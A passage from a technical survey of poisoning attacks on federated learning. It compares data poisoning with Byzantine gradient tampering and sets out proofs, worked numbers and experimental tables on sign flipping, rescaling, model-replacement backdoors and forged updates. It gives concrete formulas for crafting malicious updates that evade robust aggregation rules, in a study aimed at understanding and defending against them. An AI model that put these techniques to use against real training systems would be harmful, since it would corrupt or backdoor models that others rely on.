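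The constants in the bounds are far apart, however. With two bad clients in ten, the construction in the proof makes an error of about $0.06\,G^2/\mu$ unavoidable, while the upper bound for the trimmed mean is $12\,G^2/\mu$, so the two threats could still differ within that range. The bounds on training time match only when the loss curves about equally in all directions. Otherwise they differ by a factor that Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture is unavoidable.

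They also compared poisoning all the data at some clients with poisoning the same overall fraction of data spread evenly across every client. If $b$ of the $m$ examples at every client are poisoned, the additional error is of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of gradients within one client's data. This error does not depend on how much the clients differ from one another, so when they differ a lot, poisoning all the data at one client in ten can do more harm than poisoning one example in ten at every client.

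### Unequal guarantees for new data

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data. The difference between the two losses is the generalisation error, and Boudou and colleagues proved that Byzantine clients can increase it more than data poisoners can. They used a measure called uniform stability. Take two sets of honest training data, $S$ and $S'$, that differ in a single example at one client, and train a model on each. The algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every possible example $z$,

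$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the expectation is over any randomness in training. The expected generalisation error is then at most $\varepsilon$. If one example can change the model a lot, the model may have learned something peculiar to that example.

Suppose training runs for $T$ rounds with learning rate $\gamma$, the loss is convex, and every gradient computed from data has norm at most $C$. Without bad clients, $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\gamma C^2 T/(nm)$, which shrinks as clients collect more data. Bad clients add a term that more data does not reduce. Under SMEA, the rule that averages the most consistent group of $n-f$ updates, this term is $\gamma C^2 T$ times a factor that depends on the attack. For data poisoning, the factor is $\Theta(f/(n-f))$, meaning that the worst case grows at this rate, up to a constant.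 For Byzantine clients, it is $\Omega(\sqrt{f/(n-2f)})$, meaning that it grows at least this fast, up to a constant, when a third or more of the clients are bad.

A data poisoner can cause instability by setting up a near tie. With three clients, one of them bad, and the loss $z\theta$ from above, SMEA averages the two closest gradients. Suppose the two honest clients send 0 and −1, and the poisoner has chosen data that make it send 0.99. SMEA averages 0 and 0.99, so the aggregate is 0.495. If one of the hundred examples at the client sending 0 changes from 0 to −1, that client's gradient becomes −0.01, which is closer to −1 than to 0.99. SMEA then averages −0.01 and −1, and the aggregate becomes −0.505. Changing one example has reversed the direction of training, even though the poisoner's data stayed the same.

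Byzantine clients can drive the two models further apart. Suppose four of ten clients are Byzantine, three honest clients send 1 and three send −1, so the honest average is 0. In the construction by Boudou and colleagues, the Byzantine clients each send about 2.06. SMEA then averages the most consistent group of six, which is the four Byzantine clients and two of the honest clients that sent 1. The aggregate is 1.71, which is larger than any honest gradient. In the second run, one example at one honest client changes from 1 to 0, so that client's gradient drops slightly below 1. The Byzantine clients detect this change and send an enormous number instead, so SMEA rejects them and the aggregate is close to 0. The two models therefore move apart by about $1.71\gamma$ every round.

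A data poisoner can do neither of these things. Its gradients cannot exceed 1, and it chose its data before the example changed.

The formulas in the proofs also show how large the gap is. The table gives the instability caused by bad clients as a multiple of $\gamma C^2 T$ and omits terms that vanish when clients have a lot of data.

| Bad clients | Data poisoning, at most | Byzantine clients, at least |
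|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 in 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 48 in 100 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 498 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

The proven difference is modest until almost half the clients are bad. When fewer than a third are bad, Boudou and colleagues prove only a weaker lower bound for Byzantine clients, $\Omega(f/(n-2f))$, which differs from the data-poisoning rate by at most a constant factor. With two bad clients in ten, any group of eight that includes both must also include six of the eight honest clients. If four honest clients send 1 and four send −1, the group must contain both values. This makes the group less consistent, so the bad clients have to send more moderate values to stay in it.

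Boudou and colleagues conjecture that this weaker bound is the true rate for SMEA, but their upper limit is much higher. With two bad clients in ten, that limit is at least 1.15, compared with 0.67 in the table. In a simulation with 15 clients, Byzantine clients caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning at every number of bad clients from one to seven. The simulation cannot show whether the gap when fewer than a third of clients are bad is a constant factor or grows with the number of clients.

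Stability gives only an upper limit on generalisation error, so an unstable algorithm can still generalise well. Boudou and colleagues constructed a case in which each client has one example and only one client's example is random. In this case, the generalisation error equals the instability divided by $4(n-f)$, and the gap between the threats carries over in full to generalisation error. Their construction doesn't show how common such cases are when clients hold thousands of examples. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, they have upper limits that differ in the same way, but no matching lower limits.

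The construction suggests two defences. Capping the length of the aggregate would stop Byzantine clients from pushing it beyond the range of honest gradients. If clients also had to prove cryptographically that each update came from a dataset fixed in advance, Byzantine clients could still submit updates computed from false data, but could not tamper with the gradients directly.

### Why the two results are compatible

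The 2024 guarantees depend on how far the aggregate lies from the honest average. In the worst case, the bad clients send vectors that honest clients could also have sent, which a data poisoner can do too. The proof of the upper bound does not depend on where the bad vectors came from. Stability depends on how much the outcome changes when one honest example changes, so a client that can see that change and respond to it has an advantage that training error does not measure.

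The two papers also make different assumptions. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume in their main comparison that honest clients draw fresh examples every round, so their result already applies to new data. Boudou and colleagues let clients reuse a fixed dataset, as most real clients do, so a model can overfit to it. The lower bound in Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2024 paper uses a squared loss, which lets a data poisoner produce a gradient of any size. Boudou and colleagues cap the gradients that data can produce, but a Byzantine client can ignore the cap. The 2024 guarantees match only while the share of bad clients stays a fixed distance below half, and the stability gap is largest as that share approaches half.

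An operator who cares only about the quality of each training step therefore has little reason to treat gradient tampering and data poisoning differently. But whether clients can send vectors that no dataset would produce does matter for the model's performance on new data.

### Tests with flipped labels

Boudou and colleagues list several experiments, run before anyone had proved a gap, in which accuracy on new data fell further under altered updates than under data poisoning. One set comes from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2020), which compared label flipping with updates designed to get past robust rules. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* also found mislabelled data much less effective than an update the attacker had scaled up, but that attack aimed to make the model misclassify chosen inputs,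 a goal the stability proofs do not cover.

These tests probably exaggerate the difference, because they compare a crude form of data poisoning with carefully designed updates. A client that flips labels by a fixed rule ignores the model and the other clients. The experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues are fairer, since both attackers pursue the same malicious gradient but one can only produce it through images, and they still found a large gap. With plain averaging and Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each step, the unpoisoned network reached 67 per cent accuracy. Malicious gradients that made up 1 per cent of the batch reduced this to about 10 per cent, while the same share of poisoned images left it at about 66 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, poisoned images lowered accuracy only to between 61 and 63 per cent, though training took several times as long. Adam is not a complete defence,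 however. On a small vision transformer, another type of network, two of the three data attacks reduced accuracy to random guessing at higher levels of poisoning.

Label flipping can be so weak that a robust rule does more harm than the attack. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied networks without a server, in which each client combines its model with those of its neighbours. In one test, ten clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, each with images of only one digit. One client replaced every label $b$ with $9-b$. A plain weighted mean remained accurate on both networks tested. Five robust rules were much less accurate on one network than on the other, and on that network they were also less accurate than the mean.

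When each client holds a different digit, an honest update looks like an outlier, and removing it may remove the only information about that digit. A robust rule also works with whatever neighbours a client happens to have. One poisoner in ten may be one neighbour in three for a particular client, whereas repeated averaging spreads its influence over the whole network. Peng and colleagues identify three situations in which the mean can do better, provided the clients' data differ enough:

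- the share of poisoners among some client's neighbours is higher than in the network as a whole;
- the honest clients lose contact with one another once the poisoners are left out;
- honest clients have few links to one another, and poisoners make up a large share of some client's neighbours.

With a central server, the local and overall shares are the same, but Peng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the mean robust to label poisoning there too. A rough calculation with two poisoners in ten clients shows why. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average. The plain average is then off by at most $0.2A$. Against arbitrary updates, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.58 times the honest standard deviation, where 0.58 is the square root of the best possible $\kappa$ of 1/3. In a simple classifier, false labels can distort a gradient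 only by a limited amount. When the clients' data differ widely, $A$ is of the same order as the spread of the honest clients' gradients, so the average may well be the safer choice.

This reasoning does not apply to data poisoning in general. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, attackers changed both the images and the labels and adapted them to the model at every step, and plain averaging failed with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. An operator can do without a robust rule only if there is good reason to think attackers can change nothing but labels.

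## Experiments with flipped signs and rescaled updates

A malicious client can train on clean data and then corrupt its finished update by multiplying it by a number. Sign flipping multiplies the update by −1, which reverses its direction without changing its size. Rescaling multiplies it by a positive number λ, which changes only its size. Multiplying by −λ combines the two. Researchers often use these attacks to test defences because they are simple and require no knowledge of the other clients' updates.

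### Direction and size

Suppose $n-f$ honest clients each send the same update $g$, and $f$ attackers each send $-\lambda g$. The average is then

$$\frac{(n-f)\,g - f\lambda g}{n} = \frac{n-f-\lambda f}{n}\, g$$

which points the wrong way if $\lambda > (n-f)/f$. With two attackers in ten, λ must exceed 4. If each honest client sends 1, a factor of −2 leaves the aggregate at 0.4, while a factor of −10 turns it to −1.2. Plain sign flipping has λ = 1, so it can reverse the average only if more than half the clients are attackers. A smaller group merely shortens the step, from 1 to 0.6 in this example.

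The usual defence against oversized updates is norm clipping. The server sets a maximum length $c$ and replaces each update $g$ with

$$g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Clipping shortens any update longer than $c$ without changing its direction. With $c=1$, an update of −10 becomes −1, the same as an ordinary sign flip, and the aggregate rises from −1.2 to 0.6.

The server can compare the directions of two updates, $a$ and $b$, using cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\|b\|)$. It is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Enlarging an update doesn't change its cosine similarity with another, so this check misses an attack that changes only size. The table shows the effect of each tactic in the ten-client federation with two attackers.

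| Each attacker sends | Aggregate | Aggregate after clipping to 1 | Attacker's size | Cosine with an honest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Normal | −1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1 | Ten times normal | 1 |
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Twice normal | −1 |
| −10 | −1.2 | 0.6 | Ten times normal | −1 |

*Power to the Clients* (2025) tested clipping against "dictator" clients, which try to override everyone else's contributions. It reports that clipping stopped a single dictator, but several dictators working together still succeeded once they formed a majority. The formula predicts the same limit for sign flipping, because clipping reduces λ to 1.

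The server also has to choose the limit $c$ well. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that too strict a limit hinders learning, since it shortens honest updates too. With a looser limit of 2, the aggregate is 0.4 whether an attacker sends −2 or −10.

### Enlarging a backdoor

Rescaling first became prominent as a way to plant backdoors. If one client trains on backdoored examples and sends the result unchanged, averaging dilutes its update and the shared model soon forgets the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described a way around this, model replacement, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). Let $G$ be the current shared model, $X$ the backdoored model that the attacker wants to put in its place, and $\alpha$ the attacker's weight in the average. The attacker sends $(X-G)/\alpha$, so the new model is

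$$G + \alpha\,\frac{X-G}{\alpha} + \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \alpha_i \Delta_i = X + \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \alpha_i \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is honest client $i$'s update and $\alpha_i$ its weight. With ten equal clients, the attacker multiplies its update by ten.

Blanchard and colleagues use almost the same calculation to prove that one client can control an average, but here the attacker ignores the honest updates. This is reasonable late in training. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that honest updates may differ a lot when clients hold different data, but near convergence they tend to cancel out, so their sum is close to zero. Model replacement works in any round but is more effective at this stage, and the backdoor takes effect immediately. A smaller scaling factor does not fully replace the model but can still plant the backdoor.

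*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji et al.) proposed a similar method, explicit boosting, which enlarges only the malicious part of the update. In one test, ten clients trained a model to recognise clothing and shoes. One attacker multiplied its malicious update by ten to make the model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds, the shared model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker, yet it still became accurate on other images.

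Two checks could expose the attacker. When the server added only the attacker's update to the current model, the result was much less accurate than the shared model. The update was also sparser than an honest one, and its values covered a smaller range. A limit on size alone could therefore miss a boosted update. Boosting does not necessarily make an update larger than an honest one, presumably because the change needed to misclassify one image can be small to begin with.

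*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than a backdoor that malicious clients build up over several rounds.

### Reversed updates in aircraft-engine training

The reversal condition assumes that honest updates agree, and an experiment with aircraft engines suggests how much damage an attack can do when they don't. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, trained a small neural network to predict how many more flights an engine could make before failing. They used simulated sensor data from NASA and gave each of four clients the data for 50 engines. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. Every client took part in all 50 rounds, and the attacker multiplied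 its update by −2 or −10.

The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, in flights, averaged over five runs. This measure gives extra weight to large mistakes. Mitra and colleagues repeated the experiment with six clients.

| Attack | Mean, 4 clients | Median, 4 clients | Krum, 4 clients | Mean, 6 clients | Median, 6 clients | Krum, 6 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
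| One client, −2 | 73.6 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 36.4 | 18.7 | 19.2 |
| One client, −10 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 84.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Two clients, −10 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best round of each run, which Mitra and colleagues chose using the test data. The failures are more striking because they appear even in these rounds.

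With one attacker among four clients, the reversal threshold is 3. A factor of −2 should have left the average pointing the right way at a quarter of its normal length, but it ruined the model, probably because the honest updates partly cancelled each other. If the three honest clients together contribute only 1.5 in the direction that the attacker opposes, instead of 3, a factor of −2 is enough to reverse the average. The same cancellation makes model replacement work late in training. With six clients, the threshold rises to 5, and the error under the −2 attack was half as large.

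The size of the factor made almost no difference to the median or Krum. Mitra and colleagues' more convincing explanation for Krum is that it rejects the attacker's update either way and tends to choose the same honest client. They also say that Krum's selection rule depends on direction and not on size, which can't be right, because Krum compares distances, and enlarging an update changes its distance from the others. In four of the five runs with four clients, the update from the client it usually chose led to an error of about 19. In the fifth, Krum chose an honest client whose model fitted poorly, and the error was about 41. Because the error varied so much between runs, the small differences between the median and Krum against one attacker in four mean little.

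The median failed when two of four clients were attackers, because it needs an honest majority. The trimmed mean failed even with two attackers among six clients, because it removed only one value from each end. Krum kept the error at 24.0 with two attackers among four clients, although no rule can guarantee robustness when half the clients are malicious. The two attackers did not coordinate. Each multiplied its own update by −10, which also made the distance between their updates ten times as large. Krum favours updates with close neighbours, so it usually chose an honest one. This result is weak evidence of how Krum would perform against attackers who coordinate their updates.

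### Rescaled models on a blockchain

Some federations replace the central server with a blockchain, a shared ledger that many machines maintain and participants can read. *FedECPA* (Olapojoye, Salman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this openness makes rescaling easier. To choose a suitable scaling factor, an attacker needs to know how many clients are taking part. In an ordinary federation this number may be available only to the server, but on a blockchain anyone can estimate it from the number of transactions. If the models are unencrypted, the attacker can also read what the honest clients sent.

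The ledger makes it harder to alter a submitted model or deny having sent it, but if client 10 sends −10, the ledger records that number accurately and the average still includes it. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, point out that most blockchain designs focus on authentication and record-keeping and offer little resistance to poisoning.

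Olapojoye and colleagues simulated 100 clients training a model to recognise handwritten digits. Ten malicious clients attacked in rounds 45 and 95 of 100. They multiplied their entire local models, rather than just the changes, by factors ranging from 100 to 1,000, although the printed formula for these factors does not produce those values. The proposed defence, FedECPA, removes outlying weights before averaging. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

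| Clients' data | Round | Plain average | MultiKrum | FedECPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 45 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Similar | 100 | 93 | 94 | 98 |
| Two digits per client | 45 | 1 | 16 | 87 |
| Two digits per client | 100 | 29 | 51 | 89 |

Without an attack, plain averaging ended at 97 per cent when the clients had similar data and 90 per cent when each had only two digits. The attack therefore did far more lasting damage when the clients' data differed.

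In round 50, MultiKrum's accuracy on the uneven data was 1 per cent, well below the 10 per cent that guessing would achieve. This is surprising because a model hundreds of times larger than the others should be far from all of them and easy to reject, even if the honest models differ. The poor performance may reflect the settings in this experiment more than a general weakness against rescaling.

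For each model weight, FedECPA finds the 25th and 75th percentiles of the clients' values. It treats a value as an outlier if it is below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the gap between the two percentiles. If nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, and a tenth sends −19, the percentiles are 0.675 and 1.225. The accepted range is then −0.15 to 2.05, so the filter removes −19.

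Olapojoye and colleagues say the filter excludes a client whose weights fall outside the range, and they expect honest clients to stay inside it. An honest client is unlikely to do so for every weight. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 0.7 per cent of them fall outside such a range without any attack, which would be about 950 of the digit model's 136,074 weights for each honest client. The filter can work only if it discards individual weights or tolerates a fair number of outliers per client.

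FedECPA also became less effective as the share of attackers approached 20 per cent. When clients held similar data, MultiKrum did slightly better than FedECPA once the share exceeded 15 per cent. Attackers who all send extreme values on the same side shift one of the percentiles towards those values. Once they make up more than a quarter of the clients, their values set the limit.

### Checks on direction and their false alarms

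A sign flip doesn't change an update's size, so a check on size can't detect it, and the server needs a direction to compare each update with. In FLTrust, a defence from 2021, the server computes its own gradient on a small clean dataset and gives no weight to a client whose update has a negative cosine similarity with that gradient. Other filters compare clients' updates with one another.

The server can use less computation by checking the proportions of positive and negative entries in an update. If 55 per cent of the entries in an honest update are positive, flipping the signs reduces that to 45 per cent. But if positive and negative entries are equally common, flipping them all leaves the proportions unchanged and the check fails. The server then has to compare the signs entry by entry, which gives a rough measure of direction.

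The system in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) judges clients over many rounds, giving each a reputation score and using the scores to select participants. In a test with 11 honest clients and one that reversed its gradients, the attacker's score stayed around 0.05 while the honest clients' scores were at least 0.85. When nobody attacked, the system reached about 80 per cent accuracy, the same as plain averaging, whereas other attack-resistant methods reached about 60 per cent.

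Direction checks cause false alarms when honest clients have different data. Suppose two honest clients train a model with two parameters and send the updates (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both updates raise the first parameter, but their cosine similarity is −0.6. A filter that treats a negative value as a sign of attack would wrongly flag at least one of them. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes this problem with FoolsGold, a defence that compares the directions of clients' updates to find groups of fake clients under one attacker's control.

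Size checks have the same difficulty. If the shared model fits a client's unusual data badly, that client's honest gradient may be much longer than the others'. Loosening the limits reduces false alarms but lets attackers send larger malicious updates. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) recommends filtering more cautiously when clients' data differ and bounding the updates, so that the server relies less on excluding clients. It suggests that the server may need a trusted reference, such as a clean validation set, when the differences are large.

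Clipping is gentler than exclusion because an honest client with an unusually long update keeps some of its influence. But it offers less protection when honest clients disagree. If five honest clients send 1 and three send −1, the honest average is 0.25. Two attackers who send −1 bring the aggregate to zero, even though all ten updates are the same size and within the clipping limit.

### Detecting attackers and preserving accuracy

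*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a defence identifying attackers without protecting the model, and of a model remaining accurate although the server had identified no attackers. The paper's system scores each update on six signals, including its size, its cosine similarity with a gradient computed by the server, the signs of its entries and its Shapley value, which estimates how much the client contributes to the model's performance.

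The experiments tested the system on about 7,000 brain scans, which the model had to sort into four stages of Alzheimer's disease. Ten simulated clients, four of them malicious, held very different mixtures of scans. The detection score in the table is the F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that were correct. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 means the system caught no attackers.

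| Attack | Defence | Detection score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update multiplied by 20 | Full system | 97.4 | 89.1 |
| Update multiplied by 20 | Cosine and size signals only | 96.9 | 78.8 |
| Update multiplied by 20 | None | – | 78.8 |
| Sign flip | Full system | 0 | 65.2 |
| Sign flip | None | – | 66.4 |

Each row comes from a single run. Accuracies for the two attacks are probably not comparable, because shorter training limited other runs in the study to about 65 per cent.

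Cosine and size signals alone identified nearly all the attackers who sent enlarged updates, but the model was no more accurate than with no defence. Detection helps only if the server then reduces the attackers' influence. In a similar run with the full system, the trust scores of all ten clients lay between 0.322 and 0.340, so the scores barely separated attackers from honest clients. The improvement in accuracy came almost entirely from the Shapley values.

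The system detected none of the sign-flipping clients, yet accuracy held steady. Karami and colleagues credit the steady accuracy partly to how their system weights clients, but averaging without a defense did just as well. Another possible explanation is that, by the simple formula, the average update from six honest clients and four sign-flipping clients still points in the right direction, at a fifth of its normal length.

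Another of their tests casts doubt on whether accuracy was a sensitive measure. Average accuracy stayed at 64.35 per cent as they varied the share of flippers from 10 to 60 per cent. With 60 per cent flippers, the average update should have reversed, and the detection score was only 33, so the defence is unlikely to have prevented all the damage. The training runs were probably too short for much harm to show. They are weak evidence that sign flipping is harmless, particularly since a factor of −2 ruined the aircraft-engine model.

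The system missed sign flips even though two of its six signals were meant to catch them. Removing the cosine signal or the sign signal did not change the result. In five further runs with similar data at every client, the system caught every attacker that multiplied its update by 30 but only about a tenth of those that flipped signs.

When clients had different data, FLTrust, which relies on cosine similarity, had an average detection score of 41, compared with 13 for the six-signal system. But the scores varied widely over only three runs, and with similar data FLTrust scored 4 and the six-signal system 16. Neither system reliably detected reversed updates, although cosine similarity should in theory make them easy to recognise.

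An attack can also succeed while accuracy stays stable. In the aircraft-engine study, one attacker planted a backdoor by adding a false temperature reading to 30 per cent of its training examples and labelling those engines healthy. It then trained normally and sent its update without enlarging it. Under plain averaging with four clients, the model's prediction error barely changed, from 16.6 to 16.9. But when Mitra and colleagues added the false reading to data from engines close to failure, the model classified 95 per cent of them as healthy. With six clients, the share fell to 46 per cent because the additional honest updates diluted the attacker's. Replacing plain averaging with Krum reduced the share to 6 per cent with four clients and 3 per cent with six.

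## Experiments with forged gradients that resemble honest ones

A filter can detect a reversed or enlarged update by its direction or size. An attacker can avoid both signs by forging a gradient that lies within the normal spread of honest updates. This moves the aggregate only a little, but even a small shift can stop training if the honest clients' updates vary widely or the true gradient is small.

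Researchers usually test forged gradients with the attacker controlling about a fifth of the clients, but their assumptions about what the attacker knows vary much more.

### A small shift in every parameter

The best-known forgery comes from *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter, let $\mu$ be the average of the honest updates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Every attacker sends

$$\mu - z\sigma$$

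where $z$ is small enough that some honest updates lie even further from the average. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, the plain average becomes

$$\mu - \frac{f}{n}\,z\sigma$$

As Xu and colleagues point out, a positive $\mu$ therefore turns negative once $z$ exceeds $n\mu/(f\sigma)$.

If two of the ten clients are attackers, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $z$ is 1, the average falls by 0.1. This barely affects training when $\mu$ is 1, since the average is still 0.9, but when $\mu$ is 0.1 the average falls to 0 and the parameter stops moving. Late training is therefore more vulnerable, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the noise remains because each client still computes its gradient on a sample of data.

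Robust rules can increase the damage from an attack. In the table, the eight honest updates lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 above and below $\mu$, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The two attackers both send $\mu - 0.5$, and the trimmed mean and Krum are set to tolerate two attackers.

| Rule | Aggregate when μ = 1 | Aggregate when μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.83 | −0.07 |
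| Median | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Krum | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The two forged values fall in the lower half of the list, so they lower the median. Krum selects an honest update here, but a low one, because the forged values are close to it.

The experiments in *A Little Is Enough* produced the same ranking. The model learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from data split evenly among 51 clients. With a fifth of the clients malicious and $z=1$, accuracy fell by 28 per cent under plain averaging, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean, 52 per cent under Bulyan and 66 per cent under Krum. These must be relative falls, since the model reached only 59.6 per cent without an attack. Under Krum, one malicious client in twenty cut accuracy by a third.

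Accuracy fell more on noisier tasks. When every client shifted its parameters by half a standard deviation, accuracy dropped from 96 to 89 per cent on handwritten digits and from 60 to 28 per cent on CIFAR-10. On an easy task, clients' updates soon all point in the right direction, which leaves an attacker less room to shift the parameters.

Forged gradients that resemble honest ones can also hide a backdoor. In another test, 12 of the 51 clients trained the model to assign any image with a bright square in the corner to one class. Under the three robust rules, the model misclassified between 81 and 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with the square, compared with 7 per cent under plain averaging. Plain averaging is not a defence either, since a stronger version of the backdoor worked against it on handwritten digits.

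The attackers estimated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by training honestly on their own clients' data, so they did not need to see the honest clients' updates. This works well when all clients have similar data, as they did here.

### Sign statistics

These forgeries can look less suspicious than honest updates when judged by their distance from the average update or their cosine similarity with it. In a model with $d$ parameters, an honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the average, while a forged one lies about $z\sigma\sqrt d$ away. With $z=0.3$, the value that Xu and colleagues used, the forgery is less than a third as far away as a typical honest update. They also proved that its cosine similarity with the average can be higher than an honest client's.

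But where $\mu$ is small compared with $\sigma$, subtracting a positive amount from every parameter turns positive entries negative, so a forged gradient has an unusually large share of negative entries. Xu and colleagues based their defence, SignGuard, on this imbalance. The server first rejects updates whose length is less than a tenth of the median or more than three times the median. It then counts the positive, negative and zero entries in a random tenth of the parameters, groups updates with similar counts and keeps the largest group. Finally, it clips the updates that passed both checks and averages them.

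Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with 50 clients, of which ten were malicious and knew every honest gradient. On CIFAR-10, they trained a larger network than the one in *A Little Is Enough*, and it reached 93 per cent accuracy without an attack. The small-shift attack reduced accuracy to 43 per cent under MultiKrum and 27 per cent under the median. Accuracy stayed at 93 per cent under SignGuard, which accepted none of the forged gradients and about 95 per cent of the honest ones.

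SignGuard was weaker against plain sign flipping, which can leave the sign counts almost unchanged. It accepted 39 per cent of the flipped updates, and 10 per cent after Xu and colleagues added a cosine check. An attacker might also get past it by choosing a shift that preserves the counts, and later attacks succeeded this way.

### Turning the aggregate against the true gradient

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, started from what a training step requires. If $g$ is the true gradient and $A$ the aggregate, a small step against $A$ should not raise the loss as long as

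$$\langle g, A\rangle \ge 0$$

The left side is the inner product, which is negative when the two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. Most proofs about robust rules instead bound the distance between $A$ and $g$. This bound guarantees that $A$ points in the right direction only while the bound is smaller than the length of $g$, which becomes less likely late in training. Xie and colleagues argue that bounded distance is the wrong thing to prove, though they do not dispute the earlier proofs.

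They showed that the median and Krum can both fail their test, for nearly opposite reasons. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average. The forged values do not resemble the honest ones, but the median ignores how extreme they are. The theorem implies that 12 attackers among 25 clients can reverse the expected aggregate if every entry of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations.

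Krum rejects such extreme values, but it can accept a small reversed vector. If 11 of 25 clients are attackers, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 12 nearest neighbours. When all the attackers send the same vector, each forged update has ten neighbours at distance zero, so only two honest updates need to be reasonably close to it. With two attackers among ten clients, each forged update has one identical neighbour and needs five honest ones nearby, so the attack depends on attackers making up a large share of the clients.

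*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* in a single formula, $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $\bar g$ approximates the true gradient. In *A Little Is Enough*, $a$ is $-\sigma$ in each parameter. In *Fall of Empires*, $a$ is $-\bar g$, so a $\zeta$ of 1.1 reverses the honest gradient and shrinks it to a tenth of its length.

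Xie and colleagues tested the median and Krum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and attackers who knew every honest gradient. Training with the median failed when 12 attackers sent the reversed average of the honest gradients, and it stalled even when they sent zeros. Krum failed when 11 attackers sent the reversed average at between a tenth and all of its normal length, but it withstood the same attack at ten times the normal length. That explains why Krum looked safe in the original tests by Blanchard and colleagues, whose attackers sent long reversed vectors.

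The theorem for Krum would require more than 20 honest clients for a reversed vector of normal length and more than 880 for one a tenth as long. The experiment had 14, so Krum is more fragile than the theorem implies. Still, the attackers in these tests controlled nearly half the clients and knew everything about the others, and the tests don't show how smaller groups of attackers would fare.

### Forging as an optimisation problem

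Instead of fixing a formula in advance, an attacker can search for the most harmful vector that the server will accept. Fang and colleagues did this in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Let $w$ be the model that the server would produce without an attack, $w'$ the model it produces with one, and $s$ a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would have risen or fallen. The attacker chooses its vectors to maximise

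$$s^{T}(w - w')$$

which measures how far the attack pushes the parameters against their normal direction. The constraint is that both models come out of the server's aggregation rule, so the attacker has to know the rule or guess it.

In the main tests, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the data differed moderately from client to client. The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits that a neural network misclassified.

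| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attackers know only their own clients' data | Attackers know all clients' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

The attack was weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong aggregation rule. On a simpler digit classifier, vectors designed for Krum raised the error from 14 to 70 per cent under Krum, but only from 12 to 15 per cent under the trimmed mean. Vectors designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

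Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reported much stronger attacks. Their forged gradient is $\bar g + \gamma p$, where $\bar g$ is the average of the honest gradients the attacker knows, $p$ is a fixed harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the distance to move. An attacker who knows the rule maximises the distance between $\bar g$ and the aggregate. For attackers who do not, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced the rule with a general limit on how unusual the forged gradient $g_m$ may look. Under Min-Max, it can be no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other:

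$$\max_i \|g_m - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\|$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of its squared distances:

$$\sum_i \|g_m - g_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

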